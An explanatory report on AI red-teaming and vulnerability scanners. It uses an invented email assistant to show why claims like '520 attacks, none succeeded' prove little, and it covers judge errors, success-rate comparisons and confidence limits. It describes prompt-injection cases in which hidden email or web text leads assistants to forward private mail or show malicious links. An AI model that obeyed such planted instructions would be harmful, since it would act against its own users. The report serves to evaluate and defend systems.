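# Can outsiders verify that AI developers' vulnerability testing makes deployed systems secure?

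## What a developer claims when it says it tested an AI system for vulnerabilities

Red teaming means attacking a system, by hand or with software, to find its weaknesses. For example, a tester might spend an afternoon trying to get a shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's address, or a program might send the chatbot ten thousand hostile messages overnight. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces represented Prussian forces and red pieces the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency formed red teams to assess the security of classified systems, and AI developers later borrowed the term from cybersecurity.

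Developers now automate much of this work. By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had completed more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that this volume had made fully manual testing impractical. A vulnerability scanner is a tool that sends many attacks to an AI system and automatically scores the replies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has also trained a model called GPT-Red to attack the company's other models.

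A developer can say "we tested the system with automated red-teaming tools" after months of testing or after ten minutes. How much a customer can conclude from this depends on which of several different claims the developer is making.

### The basic terms

A jailbreak is an input that lets a user get an AI system to do what its developer forbids. Microsoft's testers jailbroke one image-reading model by putting a forbidden request inside a picture, though the model usually refused such requests when they were sent as text.

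In a prompt injection the attacker is someone other than the user. A third party hides instructions in material that the AI system reads, in order to change what the system does for its user. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a scammer who sends an email with hidden text, so that an assistant asked to summarize the inbox shows the recipient a malicious link. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains the underlying flaw: a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so text that should only be read can act as a command. (NIST calls this attack "indirect" prompt injection, because it also applies the term to some attacks that users type in themselves.)

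A threat model is a description of who attacks a system, what access and budget they have, and what they want to achieve. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives the example of an office assistant connected to company email, where attackers who know something about the system hide instructions to make it send them private company data. CSET compares choosing a threat model to a bank hiring a team to test its vault. Lockpicks and rope will help the team find out whether a burglar could get in, but they are of little use for finding out whether someone could talk an employee into opening the door.

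Safeguards are protections around a model, such as filters, monitoring and limits on what it may do. OpenAI, for instance, runs automated monitors that look for and block prompt injections, and it can update the monitors quickly when it discovers a new attack.

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge can be a rule, a model or a person. If 3 of 200 hidden instructions lead an assistant to send out private data, and the judge counts those three as successes, the rate is 1.5 percent.

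Customers want security assurance, which NIST defines as grounds for justified confidence that a security claim has been or will be achieved. To be justified, the confidence must rest on evidence that others can examine, and it must concern stated attacks. A customer who can read the attack logs, check the scoring and repeat some of the attacks has some assurance, while one who has read only the vendor's website has none, even if the vendor is honest.

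### An invented email assistant

Suppose a vendor sells an email assistant to other businesses. The assistant is a language model with access to an employee's mailbox, and it can summarize incoming messages, draft replies and send them. The vendor rents the model from a large developer and has added its own instructions, some filters and the connection to the mailbox. The vendor says on its website, "We ran 520 automated attacks and none succeeded."

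The vendor and product are fictitious, but researchers have described these dangers. NIST mentions one email assistant that forwards selected messages to an attacker's inbox and another that sends the malicious email on to everyone in the user's contact list, like a computer worm.

The vendor reports a clean result, meaning that none of the 520 attacks succeeded. It does not say whether the attacks were jailbreaks or prompt injections, whether any arrived as emails, who or what judged whether an attack succeeded, or whether it tested the finished assistant or only the rented model.

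### Four claims in one sentence

The vendor might be making any of four claims. They differ in the evidence that each would need.

| Claim | Evidence that would justify it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor ran a tool | Logs showing the tool, its version and settings, the date, and the attacks and replies | Missing logs, or logs in which the attacks ended in error messages and never reached the assistant |
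| The vendor found weaknesses and fixed them | A record of each weakness and its repair, with a repeat of the attack and variants of it afterwards | The old attack, or a light rewording of it, still works |
| A stated attacker succeeds less often than a stated rate | The attacker's access and budget, the judge, the number of independent trials and the number of successes | The same kind of attacker, with the same budget, reliably does better than the stated rate |
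| The product in use is secure | Low success rates for every attacker that matters, proof that the tested system is the one in use, and safeguards that limit the damage when an attack gets through | One workable attack on the product |

**Running a tool.** Readers learn almost nothing from the claim that a developer ran a testing tool, because it is equally true whether the test was thorough or useless. After reviewing 23 red-teaming resources, CSET points out that every tool has a threat model built into it. A tool can mislead if its threat model does not match the customer's problem. For example, NIST lists AdvBench, a widely cited public set of 520 attack prompts, among its benchmarks for jailbreaks, but it lists AgentDojo for prompt injection against systems that use external tools. The email assistant's vendor could truthfully report that all 520 AdvBench attacks failed against the rented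 model without ever having tested the assistant with an email.

What testers find also depends on their instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports experiments in which changing the area of risk named in the instructions affected what testers elicited about as much as changing the target model did. Finding few harms in an area therefore partly reflects the instructions, and an exercise cannot rule out harms that nobody told the testers to look for.

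Developers most readily make the substantive claim that they find vulnerabilities and fix them. OpenAI says it built GPT-Red to scale up its search for vulnerabilities "so we can fix them before wider deployment." OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the same aim for a browser agent, a system that views web pages and clicks and types for the user.

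The value of such a claim depends on what the developer does with its findings. Majumdar and colleagues write that an organization has to track them, rank them by risk, put mitigations in place and verify that the fixes create no new problems. Otherwise, they write, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise." The number of weaknesses found is a poor substitute for a record of these steps. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which a large set of attacks could be one attack repeated, and in which training on more attacks left AI agents easier to hijack. A vendor that announces thousands of attacks may have found very few weaknesses, and fixes based on those attacks may not help.

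A developer can report how often a specific attacker succeeds. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI said in July 2026 that 0.05 percent of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against its model GPT-5.6 Sol. Because this claim names the attacker and gives a rate, other people could in principle check it and find it wrong.

The claim is also narrow. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends on the model together with the procedure for drawing out bad behavior, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method, so it is not a property of the model itself. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even when the model stays the same. In the July figures, for example, OpenAI reported a rate of 0.05 percent for one broad collection of attacks. For a single class of attack that GPT-Red had discovered, it reported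 a rate on the same model of "below 10%", down from more than 95 percent on the older GPT-5.1. The two results do not conflict, since "below 10%" is only a ceiling, but a customer who has seen the smaller figure cannot assume it applies to other kinds of attack.

The email vendor makes only part of such a claim. It reports the number of attacks and the number of successes, but it doesn't describe the attacker. If the trials were independent, the 520 failed attacks can support an upper limit on the success rate of similar attacks.

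**A secure product.** This is how many readers will take the vendor's sentence, and testing alone never gets there.

Calling a system "secure" is a claim about every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet, while a test covers only the attacks that someone ran. A successful attack proves a weakness, but no number of failed attacks shows that the next one will fail too. According to CSET's account of a workshop on AI testing it held in December 2024, red teaming gives an indicator that a model may fail, but readers often treat the indicator as a guarantee. When a company says "we will red-team this AI model for safety", it is announcing a test, but its audience hears a promise that the model will pass. CSET recommends treating results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions.

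NIST also cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behavior, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behavior rarer without removing it therefore leaves some prompt that an attacker could use. How much this matters in practice is less clear, because the attacker still has to find that prompt with a worthwhile amount of effort. But the result does mean that a test that finds no vulnerabilities doesn't prove there are none. Engineers in other fields sometimes avoid this problem by proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, and NIST discusses applying such methods to neural networks. These methods take a lot of resources, and NIST says researchers still have to scale them up to the large models in use.

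Finally, what was tested may differ from what is in use. Many exercises examine a model by itself, as CSET notes, while customers use a larger system with data flowing in and out, and developers keep changing both. If a test finds no vulnerabilities in a model that a vendor rents, that is little evidence of how the model will behave once the vendor connects it to a mailbox.

Some of the evidence for security must therefore come from the product's design. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output and leak any private information in that input. An email assistant that needs the user's approval to send a message to a new address limits the harm from a successful injection, whether or not the vendor tested for that injection. The customer would still want someone to test the approval step.

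### The charge of security theater

In the best-known criticism of red teaming, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether the practice was a silver bullet or "security theater", meaning a display that reassures people without protecting them. They examined six publicly documented exercises. Five tested models or products from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and one was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also surveyed 104 research papers.

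They found little agreement about what red teaming involved. Some organizations ran a single round of attacks, while others used the results of early rounds to decide where to look next. One exercise concerned risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behavior in general. The attackers were variously handpicked experts, crowdworkers, conference visitors, or language models. Crowdworkers and visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two developers reported six to seven months of red teaming before release. Most testers could only send inputs and read outputs, though some experts received versions of the model without its safeguards. Testers with little time tended to return to harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested.

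Disclosure was just as uneven. Organizers published specific examples of harmful behavior in only three of the six exercises, and one of those three released its full set of 38,961 attacks. All six exercises revealed problematic behavior, but none led to a decision to withhold the model, and it was often hard for outsiders to tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems. Feffer and colleagues warned that red teaming could be reduced to "approval-stamping", in which a company cites the exercise as an assurance without giving details of what it found or fixed.

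Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone recognizes, such as leaks of private information. The 19 papers are more relevant to someone buying an email assistant.

As Feffer and colleagues stress, this evidence covers an early period and comes from what companies chose to publish. Their charge of "theater" applies only to the use of red teaming as an answer to every safety concern. They called existing evaluations "necessary but perhaps insufficient" and noted that in each of the six cases, red teaming had exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

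Practitioners reply that a test can be worth running even if it certifies nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues grant that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. They aim to raise the cost of a successful attack, ideally well above what the attacker stands to gain, through repeated rounds of attack and repair. NIST similarly reasons that testing before release can close off many routes, making attacks harder than some attackers can or will attempt. For example, OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product changes, and others to better policy enforcement or further training of the classifiers that monitor for misuse.

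The reply is a convincing defense of finding and fixing vulnerabilities, but it does not show that a tested system is secure, which is the inference the critics disputed. The two sides therefore disagree less than their rhetoric implies. The open questions between them are factual ones about how often developers verify their repairs and whether those repairs greatly increase the resources an attack requires. Bullwinkel and colleagues conceded in January 2025 that jailbreaking most models still required few resources.

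In any case, the reply doesn't help the email vendor much. This kind of testing is valuable for the weaknesses it exposes, and the vendor reports a run that exposed none. If earlier runs found holes that its engineers then closed, a customer would learn more from a list of those holes than from the 520 failed attempts.

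## How the testing tools search for vulnerabilities and score what they find

The email vendor's figure of 520 attacks and no successes comes from a process the vendor doesn't describe. A scanner takes or writes an attack, sends it to a target, records the reply, has a judge decide whether the attack worked, and counts the results. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at the technology company Fujitsu compared four scanners in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) and found that all four use this design. The tools carry out each step differently, and these differences can change the final number a lot even when the tested system stays the same.

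### From an attack to a score

Suppose the vendor wants to know whether a hidden instruction can make its assistant forward an invoice to a stranger.

The scanner first needs attacks. Some come from a fixed list that people wrote in advance, which makes the run a static test. Static tests cost little to run and are easy to repeat. Other attacks come from an attacker model, a language model told to write hostile messages for the specific target. In some tools, the attacker model also reads each of the target's replies and revises its next message, which makes it an adaptive attacker. In the vendor's case, the attack is an email with an instruction in hidden text.

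The scanner then delivers the attack to the target. In this test the target is the finished assistant, so the tester puts the email in its mailbox and has it summarize the message.

Next, the scanner records what happened. For a chatbot, the text of the reply is usually enough. But the email assistant could return a harmless summary while forwarding the invoice, so the record also has to include its actions.

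A judge then labels the record 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. Many judges are rules, such as searching the reply for a refusal phrase or for a word the attack told the model to print. A model judge is a language model that reads the attack and the reply and applies written criteria (a rubric). People can judge too, but a large scan produces more replies than they can read.

Finally, the scanner divides the number of successes by the number of attempts to get the attack success rate. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, a later Fujitsu study, write this as a formula that makes the role of the judge explicit. With J for the judge, it is

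ASR(J) = (1/N) × Σ J(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

where N is the number of attacks, xᵢ is one attack, M(xᵢ) is the model's reply to it, and J(xᵢ, M(xᵢ)) is the judge's label, 1 or 0. The J on the left is there because the rate depends on the judge as well as on the model. If one judge labels 6 of 200 replies as successes and another labels 20 of the same 200, the rates are 3 percent and 10 percent.

### Four tools that anyone can install

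Garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo and Giskard are open source, unlike OpenAI's in-house attacker GPT-Red. The versions in the table come from each project's own page as of December 2026, except for Promptfoo's. Its version is the May 28, 2026 release, which the software index ecosyste.ms listed as the latest at the start of June.

| Tool | Owner and version | What it can attack | Where the attacks come from | How it judges |
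|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garak | NVIDIA, 0.18.0 | Bare models and full applications with filters and tools | More than 190 probes, some fixed and some adaptive | Each probe has its own detectors; in version 0.13.2, 82 percent of the built-in ones were rules |
| PyRIT | Microsoft, 1.2.1 | Models, and full applications through a web connection or an automated browser | Automated scans, attacker models that hold conversations, and human testers | Mainly model judges in 2024, giving a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, or a score from 0 to 1 |
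| Promptfoo | OpenAI, 0.121.13 | Models, web services and applications in a browser | Models write attacks for each type of weakness, and "strategies" disguise or escalate them | Mainly a model judge with a rubric |
| Giskard | Giskard, 3.0.1 | Any model, agent or pipeline that a tester can call from Python | A model writes attacks from a description of the target; a stored set of prompt injections | Text matching, similarity of meaning, or a model judge |

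The chipmaker NVIDIA maintains Garak together with outside contributors. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, Garak by default runs every active probe and collects five replies to each prompt. Because Garak counts every reply, a result of 840/840 means that 840 replies passed, which takes only 168 prompts at the default setting.

Microsoft's AI red team built PyRIT for both manual and automated attacks. Microsoft's *PyRIT* lists a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a code library for building new attacks. In the version Brokman and colleagues tried, an attacker model could converse with the target, and a judge model decided after each reply whether the attack had succeeded and whether to continue. The judge's mistakes therefore affect the search as well as the count of successful attacks, because if it wrongly labels a reply a success, the conversation ends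 before the attacker has found a vulnerability.

The tools also share techniques. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* notes that PyRIT 1.0.0, released on July 24, 2026, added techniques from Garak. If a vendor reports clean results from both PyRIT and Garak, some of those results may come from the same tests.

Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes plugins, which write a hostile request for one type of weakness, such as exposure of personal data, and strategies, which determine how the request is delivered. One strategy only encodes the request in a different set of symbols. In others, an attacker model keeps trying until it succeeds or reaches a limit on attempts. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* gives the maker's estimates of how much each strategy raises the success rate, from 0–5 percent for removing the spaces between words to 20–30 percent for most encodings and 70–90 percent for the strongest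 conversational attacks. The same page warns that fixed transformations are easy to detect and that developers have often patched their models against them. A vendor could use only fixed transformations and still truthfully say that it had tested with Promptfoo.

OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it was buying Promptfoo, which now describes itself as part of OpenAI. Anyone who scans an OpenAI model with Promptfoo is therefore using a tool that the model's developer owns. The code is still open, so outsiders can inspect how the scanner works. However, a cloud service writes the attacks, so outsiders would need the logs of a particular run to see what the scanner sent.

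Giskard's scanner works from a plain-language description of the target, according to the company's *Evals, Red Teaming and Test Generation for Agentic Systems*. The description helps the scanner tailor its attacks, but it also affects what gets tested. If the email vendor wrote "an assistant that drafts friendly replies" and left out the ability to send messages, the scanner would probably generate few attacks on that ability.

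Giskard is also the name of several products. *New LLM vulnerability scanner for dynamic & multi-turn Red Teaming* (Rivera Campos, 2025) contrasted the company's free scanner, which ran basic tests, with a paid one that had more than 40 probes and adapted its attacks during a conversation. Giskard has since rebuilt the free tool with a new scanner. The paid product reached its own version 3.0 on September 1, 2026, according to Giskard's *Release Notes*.

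The choice of tool can greatly change the measured success rate. In 2024 Brokman and colleagues ran jailbreaks from four scanners against the same model, Cohere's Command R. The success rate was 73 percent with Garak, 57 percent with Giskard, 51 percent with Meta's CyberSecEval and 8 percent with PyRIT. The scanners sent different attacks and used different judges, so none of these figures can be treated as *the* jailbreak rate of Command R. The versions tested are now old, and the exact numbers no longer describe the tools.

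### How often judges are wrong

Brokman and colleagues labeled more than 1,000 replies by hand to check the scanners' judges. In the worst case, Garak's judges had a 37 percent error rate in detecting successful attacks.

Some of the errors were simple. One rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another rule looked for a name followed by a colon and missed a successful attack because the model had left out the colon. Model judges failed in other ways. One identified the forbidden advice in a reply but still scored the attack as a failure because the reply also contained a refusal. Another marked down a plain refusal to help with hacking because the scanner had invented a requirement that replies include a way for users to report problems.

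In March 2026 Erez and colleagues measured how much such errors affect Garak's results. They ran version 0.13.2 on Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with up to 100 prompts in each of 25 attack categories. They scanned each model three times and collected about 23,000 prompt-reply pairs.

Two judges then scored the same pairs. The first was Garak's own detectors, most of them rules, and the second was the language model Grok-4.1 with a general rubric. Since the replies were identical, any difference in the scores had to come from the judges. They disagreed on more than 5 percent of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six. They disagreed on 1.3 percent of replies in the category "Continuation" and 97 percent in "Misleading". Disagreement this large suggests that the judges used different criteria for success, not merely that one of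 them made mistakes.

To check which judge was right, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in the 22 disputed categories without access to the other judges' decisions. Garak's detectors matched GPT-5.2's labels on 72 percent of replies, and Grok-4.1 matched them on 89 percent. The study reports these agreement rates as accuracy, which rises by 17 percentage points when Grok replaces the original detectors.

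"Accuracy" in this study mostly means agreement with another language model, GPT-5.2. The first author labeled 200 replies and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93 percent of them. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 had counted a success where the human saw none. This is decent evidence that GPT-5.2 is a usable reference, but the only human labeler was also running the study. Grok and GPT-5.2 might also make the same mistakes, which would make Grok look somewhat more accurate than it is. Shared mistakes are a hard way to explain the large gaps, though. In the category for malware requests, for example, the old detectors agreed with GPT-5.2 on 21 percent of replies, while Grok agreed with it on 95 percent.

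Erez and colleagues also estimate that a reported success rate can be off by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, depending on the judge. (They write "±33%", meaning percentage points.) They derive the range from how often Grok and GPT-5.2 disagree. If the two disagree on a third of the replies in a category, a reported rate of 50 percent could correspond to anything from about 17 to 83 percent. Those limits assume that every error goes in the same direction. In practice, false alarms and missed successes partly cancel out, so 33 points is a calculated worst case rather than an observed shift.

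Garak's rule-based detectors beat Grok in four categories, including a test for leaked text, where they scored 88 percent against Grok's 79. When success means that a particular string appears, searching for that string is hard to improve on. In "Latent Injection", the category closest to the attack on the email assistant, the two judges scored about the same, at 89 and 91 percent. In "Topic", which tests whether a model will engage with controversial subjects, no judge agreed with GPT-5.2 on more than 63 percent of replies. Erez and colleagues suggest that in such cases the definition of success may be unclear and the test may need rewriting.

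Replacing all the detectors with Grok added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15. Replacing only the first few, where Grok helped most, raised accuracy from 72 to 82 percent for 15 cents. Cost is therefore a weak reason for a vendor to rely on inaccurate detectors.

Garak's maintainers now publish tests of their own detectors. Their *Detector Quality Metrics* defines precision as the share of flagged replies that are real successes, and recall as the share of real successes that a detector flags. A customer whose report shows few successes should ask about recall, because a detector with low recall misses attacks that worked. The maintainers combine precision and recall into an F1 score from 0 to 1, and rate a detector "critical" if it scores 0.2 or less. They have not tested every detector, and some of their reference labels come from language models.

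### When two success rates can be compared

A customer who wants to compare two vendors, or a vendor who wants to show that a fix worked, may compare two success rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison is sound only if both rates estimate the same quantity and measure it validly.

The six researchers, all at Microsoft, illustrate the first condition with an example from medicine. A study could not show that a new drug is better by comparing the share of patients alive after two years on it with the share alive after three years on an old one, however many patients took part. Comparisons of attack success rates often have the same mismatch, because testers count tries differently.

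An attacker might want 100 different things from an email assistant, such as an invoice or a customer's address. If a scanner tries to get each one 50 times, and each try has an independent 1 percent chance of working, the log will hold 5,000 attempts and about 50 successes, a success rate of about 1 percent per try.

Now suppose the tester counts a goal as achieved if any of its 50 tries worked. The chance that all 50 fail is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5 percent, so the attacker achieves about 39.5 percent of the goals. The tester can report a success rate of 1 percent per try or about 39.5 percent per goal from the same log.

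In general, if each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p at 1 percent, the rate grows as follows:

| Tries per goal | Share of goals achieved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 392 | 98.0% |

Both ways of counting are legitimate, but it is a mistake to compare a rate from one with a rate from the other. Someone deciding how many hostile emails a filter has to catch needs the rate per try, while a company that expects a persistent attacker needs the rate over many tries.

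Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* gives a formula to convert the many-try rate back into a rate per try: p ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/K). The formula works only if every try has the same chance of success. Suppose the attacker achieved one of the 100 goals on every try and never achieved the other 99. The log would again contain 50 successes in 5,000 attempts, or 1 percent per try, but the attacker would have achieved 1 percent of the goals, not 39.5 percent. A customer would need the detailed log to tell these two assistants apart.

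The 392 in the table comes from a real study, which reported that its jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded 89 percent of the time against one of Meta's Llama 2 models, while an older method succeeded 31 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the study had drawn 392 replies to each request with the new method and kept the one that looked most harmful. The study had scored only one reply per request for the older method, so the two success rates don't show which method is better.

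Repeating a forbidden question can be enough to get a model to answer it. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 forbidden questions from another study to a Llama 2 model 50 times each. They used no jailbreak, only a setting that makes replies more random. For 83 percent of the questions, at least one reply counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88 percent on the same model, though with a different judge. A vendor whose scanner asks each question once could miss most of what a user would find by asking repeatedly.

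The second condition, valid measurement, can fail because of the questions used in the attacks. Ten of the 160 questions were about political activity, and the original study reported success rates of more than 80 percent for them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten with OpenAI's policy and found that one clearly violated it, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Answering a permitted question does not show a weakness in the model, but the original study counted it as a successful attack.

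Measurement can also fail because of the judge, even if the testers use the same judge for both systems. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed. The judge correctly flags a share of the real successes, the true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly flags a share of the failures, the false positive rate (FPR). On average the scanner will then report

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally vulnerable assistants and still make one look much weaker. For example, half of all attacks might succeed against each assistant, and the judge might be right 80 percent of the time on both. If it flags 76 percent of the successes and 16 percent of the failures on the first, the scanner reports 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5, or 46 percent. If it flags 90 percent of the successes and 30 percent of the failures on the second, the scanner reports 60 percent. Chouldechova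 and colleagues cite a real case, a study in which two judges often misclassified a safe behavior of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models.

A vendor that scans its product, adds a filter and scans again can get misleading results. If the filter makes the assistant refuse in new words, a rule that searches for the old words may count the refusals as successful attacks. If the assistant starts adding an apology to every reply but still does what the attacker asked, the rule may count those replies as refusals, which makes the product look safer than it is. To catch these errors, someone has to read a sample of replies from before and after the change.

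These conditions are demanding, and few published rates come with enough detail to check whether they were met. Promptfoo advises readers to treat a rate without such details as a rough indication and not to compare it with others. This advice seems right for customers too. A fall from 40 percent to 2 percent under one fixed procedure probably reflects a real improvement against the attacks tested. But a gap of a few points between two vendors that tested separately is very little evidence that one is more secure than the other.

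### What "we used Garak" leaves unsaid

A vendor that names its testing tool tells customers who wrote the software and roughly what it can do, but not which version the vendor ran. Garak, for example, has moved from version 0.13.2, which Erez and colleagues examined, to 0.18.0. AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, reports that a release in between added confidence intervals for success rates.

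Outsiders also can't tell from a tool's name which categories of attack were tested. A Garak user can run every active probe or only one, and the probes include tests for slurs, invented software packages and leaked training text. Even a long scan may therefore contain no prompt injections.

Settings can also change the result. Some judges score each attack between 0 and 1, and the tester chooses the score at which an attack counts as a success. In Strands Agents, another testing toolkit, the default threshold is 0.3, which counts an attack as a success even if the assistant only partly complied. With a threshold of 0.7, only substantial failures by the assistant count. A vendor may have good reasons to choose 0.7, but it will report a lower attack success rate and should say which threshold it used.

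A vendor can also choose or rewrite the judge. Promptfoo grades every attack in a custom test against a rubric that the user wrote. Users of its paid version can also change the grading rules after a scan and rescore the old replies, according to Promptfoo's *Release Notes*. This is a sensible way to correct a bad judge, but it also means that the attack success rate can fall when the product hasn't changed.

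Garak can rate a system against a group of recent models, according to garak's *Calibration*. If the whole group does badly on a probe, a system can rank well above average even though many of the attacks on it succeed. A vendor that advertises a "much better than average" result should also report how often attacks succeeded.

Finally, the tools differ in how many tries they make. If the email vendor ran Garak with its default settings, its 520 attacks may be 104 prompts with five replies to each. If it ran one of Promptfoo's adaptive strategies, they may be 520 separate goals, each attempted many times. The second test would be far more thorough, but the sentence on the vendor's website could describe either.

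The vendor could clear this up with a short paragraph such as: "In November 2026 we ran the prompt-injection probes of Garak 0.18.0 against the finished assistant, using a test mailbox. We sent 104 prompts, five times each. The default detectors found no successful injections in the 520 replies and recorded actions, and an employee who read 100 of them found none either." A customer with a test account could then try to repeat the scan.

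## What it proves when a tool finds nothing

The email vendor can use its 520 failed attacks to calculate an upper limit on how often similar attacks succeed. The calculation treats every attack as an independent trial with the same chance of success and assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. Real scans rarely meet these assumptions, so the result is the strongest claim the vendor could make.

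### The highest success rate that fits a clean result

If each attack succeeds with probability p, n attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large this number is tiny, and a clean result would be a strange coincidence. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. The limit is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05:

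p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 attacks this gives 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. The common shortcut 3/n, called the "rule of three", works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

The rule of three comes from medicine, where researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that regulators now require it. When a study reports no adverse effects, another guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The rule accounts only for the number of patients.

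The limit holds "with 95 percent confidence", meaning that if the true rate were above 0.57 percent, the vendor would have had less than a 5 percent chance of a clean result. This is different from a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below the limit. A stricter customer can replace 0.05 with 0.01, which raises the limit to 0.88 percent.

Some AI researchers already report clean results this way. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of prompt injection against assistants that manage computer networks, lists one defense with no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios and gives an upper limit of 1.58 percent beside the zero, using a slightly more cautious formula. Standard software can give a wrong limit. One popular method estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, but if every attack failed, every resample will contain only failed attacks. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study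 of repeated jailbreak attempts, that method produced an interval from 0 to 0 percent when the exact upper limit was 3.6 percent.

A success rate below the 0.57 percent limit can still be dangerous, because attackers can try more than once. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the vendor has a 59 percent chance of getting a clean result from 520 attacks. Someone who then sends 1,000 hostile emails has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

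Suppose the vendor wants to promise, with 95 percent confidence, that an attacker has at most a 5 percent chance of getting through. By the same arithmetic, it needs about 58 clean trials for every try the attacker gets. The 520 trials are enough for an attacker who tries eight times. For an attacker with 1,000 tries, the vendor would need more than 58,000 clean trials.

### How far a clean result should change a customer's mind

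An upper limit doesn't tell a customer how likely it is that the product is weak. For that, the customer has to compare how often a weak system and a sound one would each pass the test. Kaur makes the comparison with a likelihood ratio. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial succeeds against a weak system and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against a sound one, which need not be zero. After n clean trials the ratio is

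Λ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

The customer multiplies the earlier odds that the system is weak by Λ. A Λ of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a Λ near 0 is strong evidence that the system is sound.

A customer might start out thinking that an assistant is equally likely to be weak or sound. If attacks succeed 1 percent of the time against a weak assistant and 0.5 percent against a sound one, 520 trials with no successful attack give a likelihood ratio of 0.07, and the probability that the assistant is weak falls from 50 to about 7 percent. If both rates are ten times lower, the vendor's statement would be the same, but the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to about 44 percent.

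A high attack success rate doesn't make a tool informative. A scanner whose judge counts any mention of the hidden instruction as a success might "break" 90 percent of weak assistants and 90 percent of sound ones. Then q₁ equals q₀ and the ratio is 1, however many trials the vendor runs. Finding nothing is equally likely for both kinds of assistant, so it gives no reason to favor either. The ratio is also 1 when the attacks are so outdated that they never work. Outdated attacks are probably the more common problem, since developers patch their systems against well-known attacks.

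A tool that reliably separates weak systems from sound ones needs very few trials. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign succeeds against 90 percent of weak systems and 10 percent of sound ones, so a single failed campaign cuts the odds that a system is weak by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts that succeeds 0.1 percent of the time against weak systems and 0.05 percent against sound ones would need about 4,400 failed trials in a row to do the same. These rates are hypothetical, and no published tool has demonstrated them.

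An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the previous reply, has run one trial. A second trial would need a fresh start, with a different operator and no shared information. A vendor that counts each message as a trial inflates n a hundredfold, and Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formula in their own favor.

Kaur also calculates how many clean trials different claims require. In the last two columns below, a sound system fails half as often as a weak one.

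| Success rate against a weak system | Trials to keep the chance of wrongly passing it below 5% | Trials to halve the odds of weakness | Trials to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

The last two columns require more trials because they assume that the sound system fails "half as often". If it never failed, about half as many trials would be enough.

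If a clean result is informative only when it at least halves the odds that a system is weak, then 520 trials are too few when the weak system's failure rate is below about 1 in 375. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as a practical ceiling, which lowers that threshold to about 1 in 72,000. For rarer failures, Kaur argues, developers should stop enlarging the test and rely on other kinds of evidence. The ceiling is debatable because automated tools can send far more than 100,000 attacks, although writing that many independent attacks is much harder.

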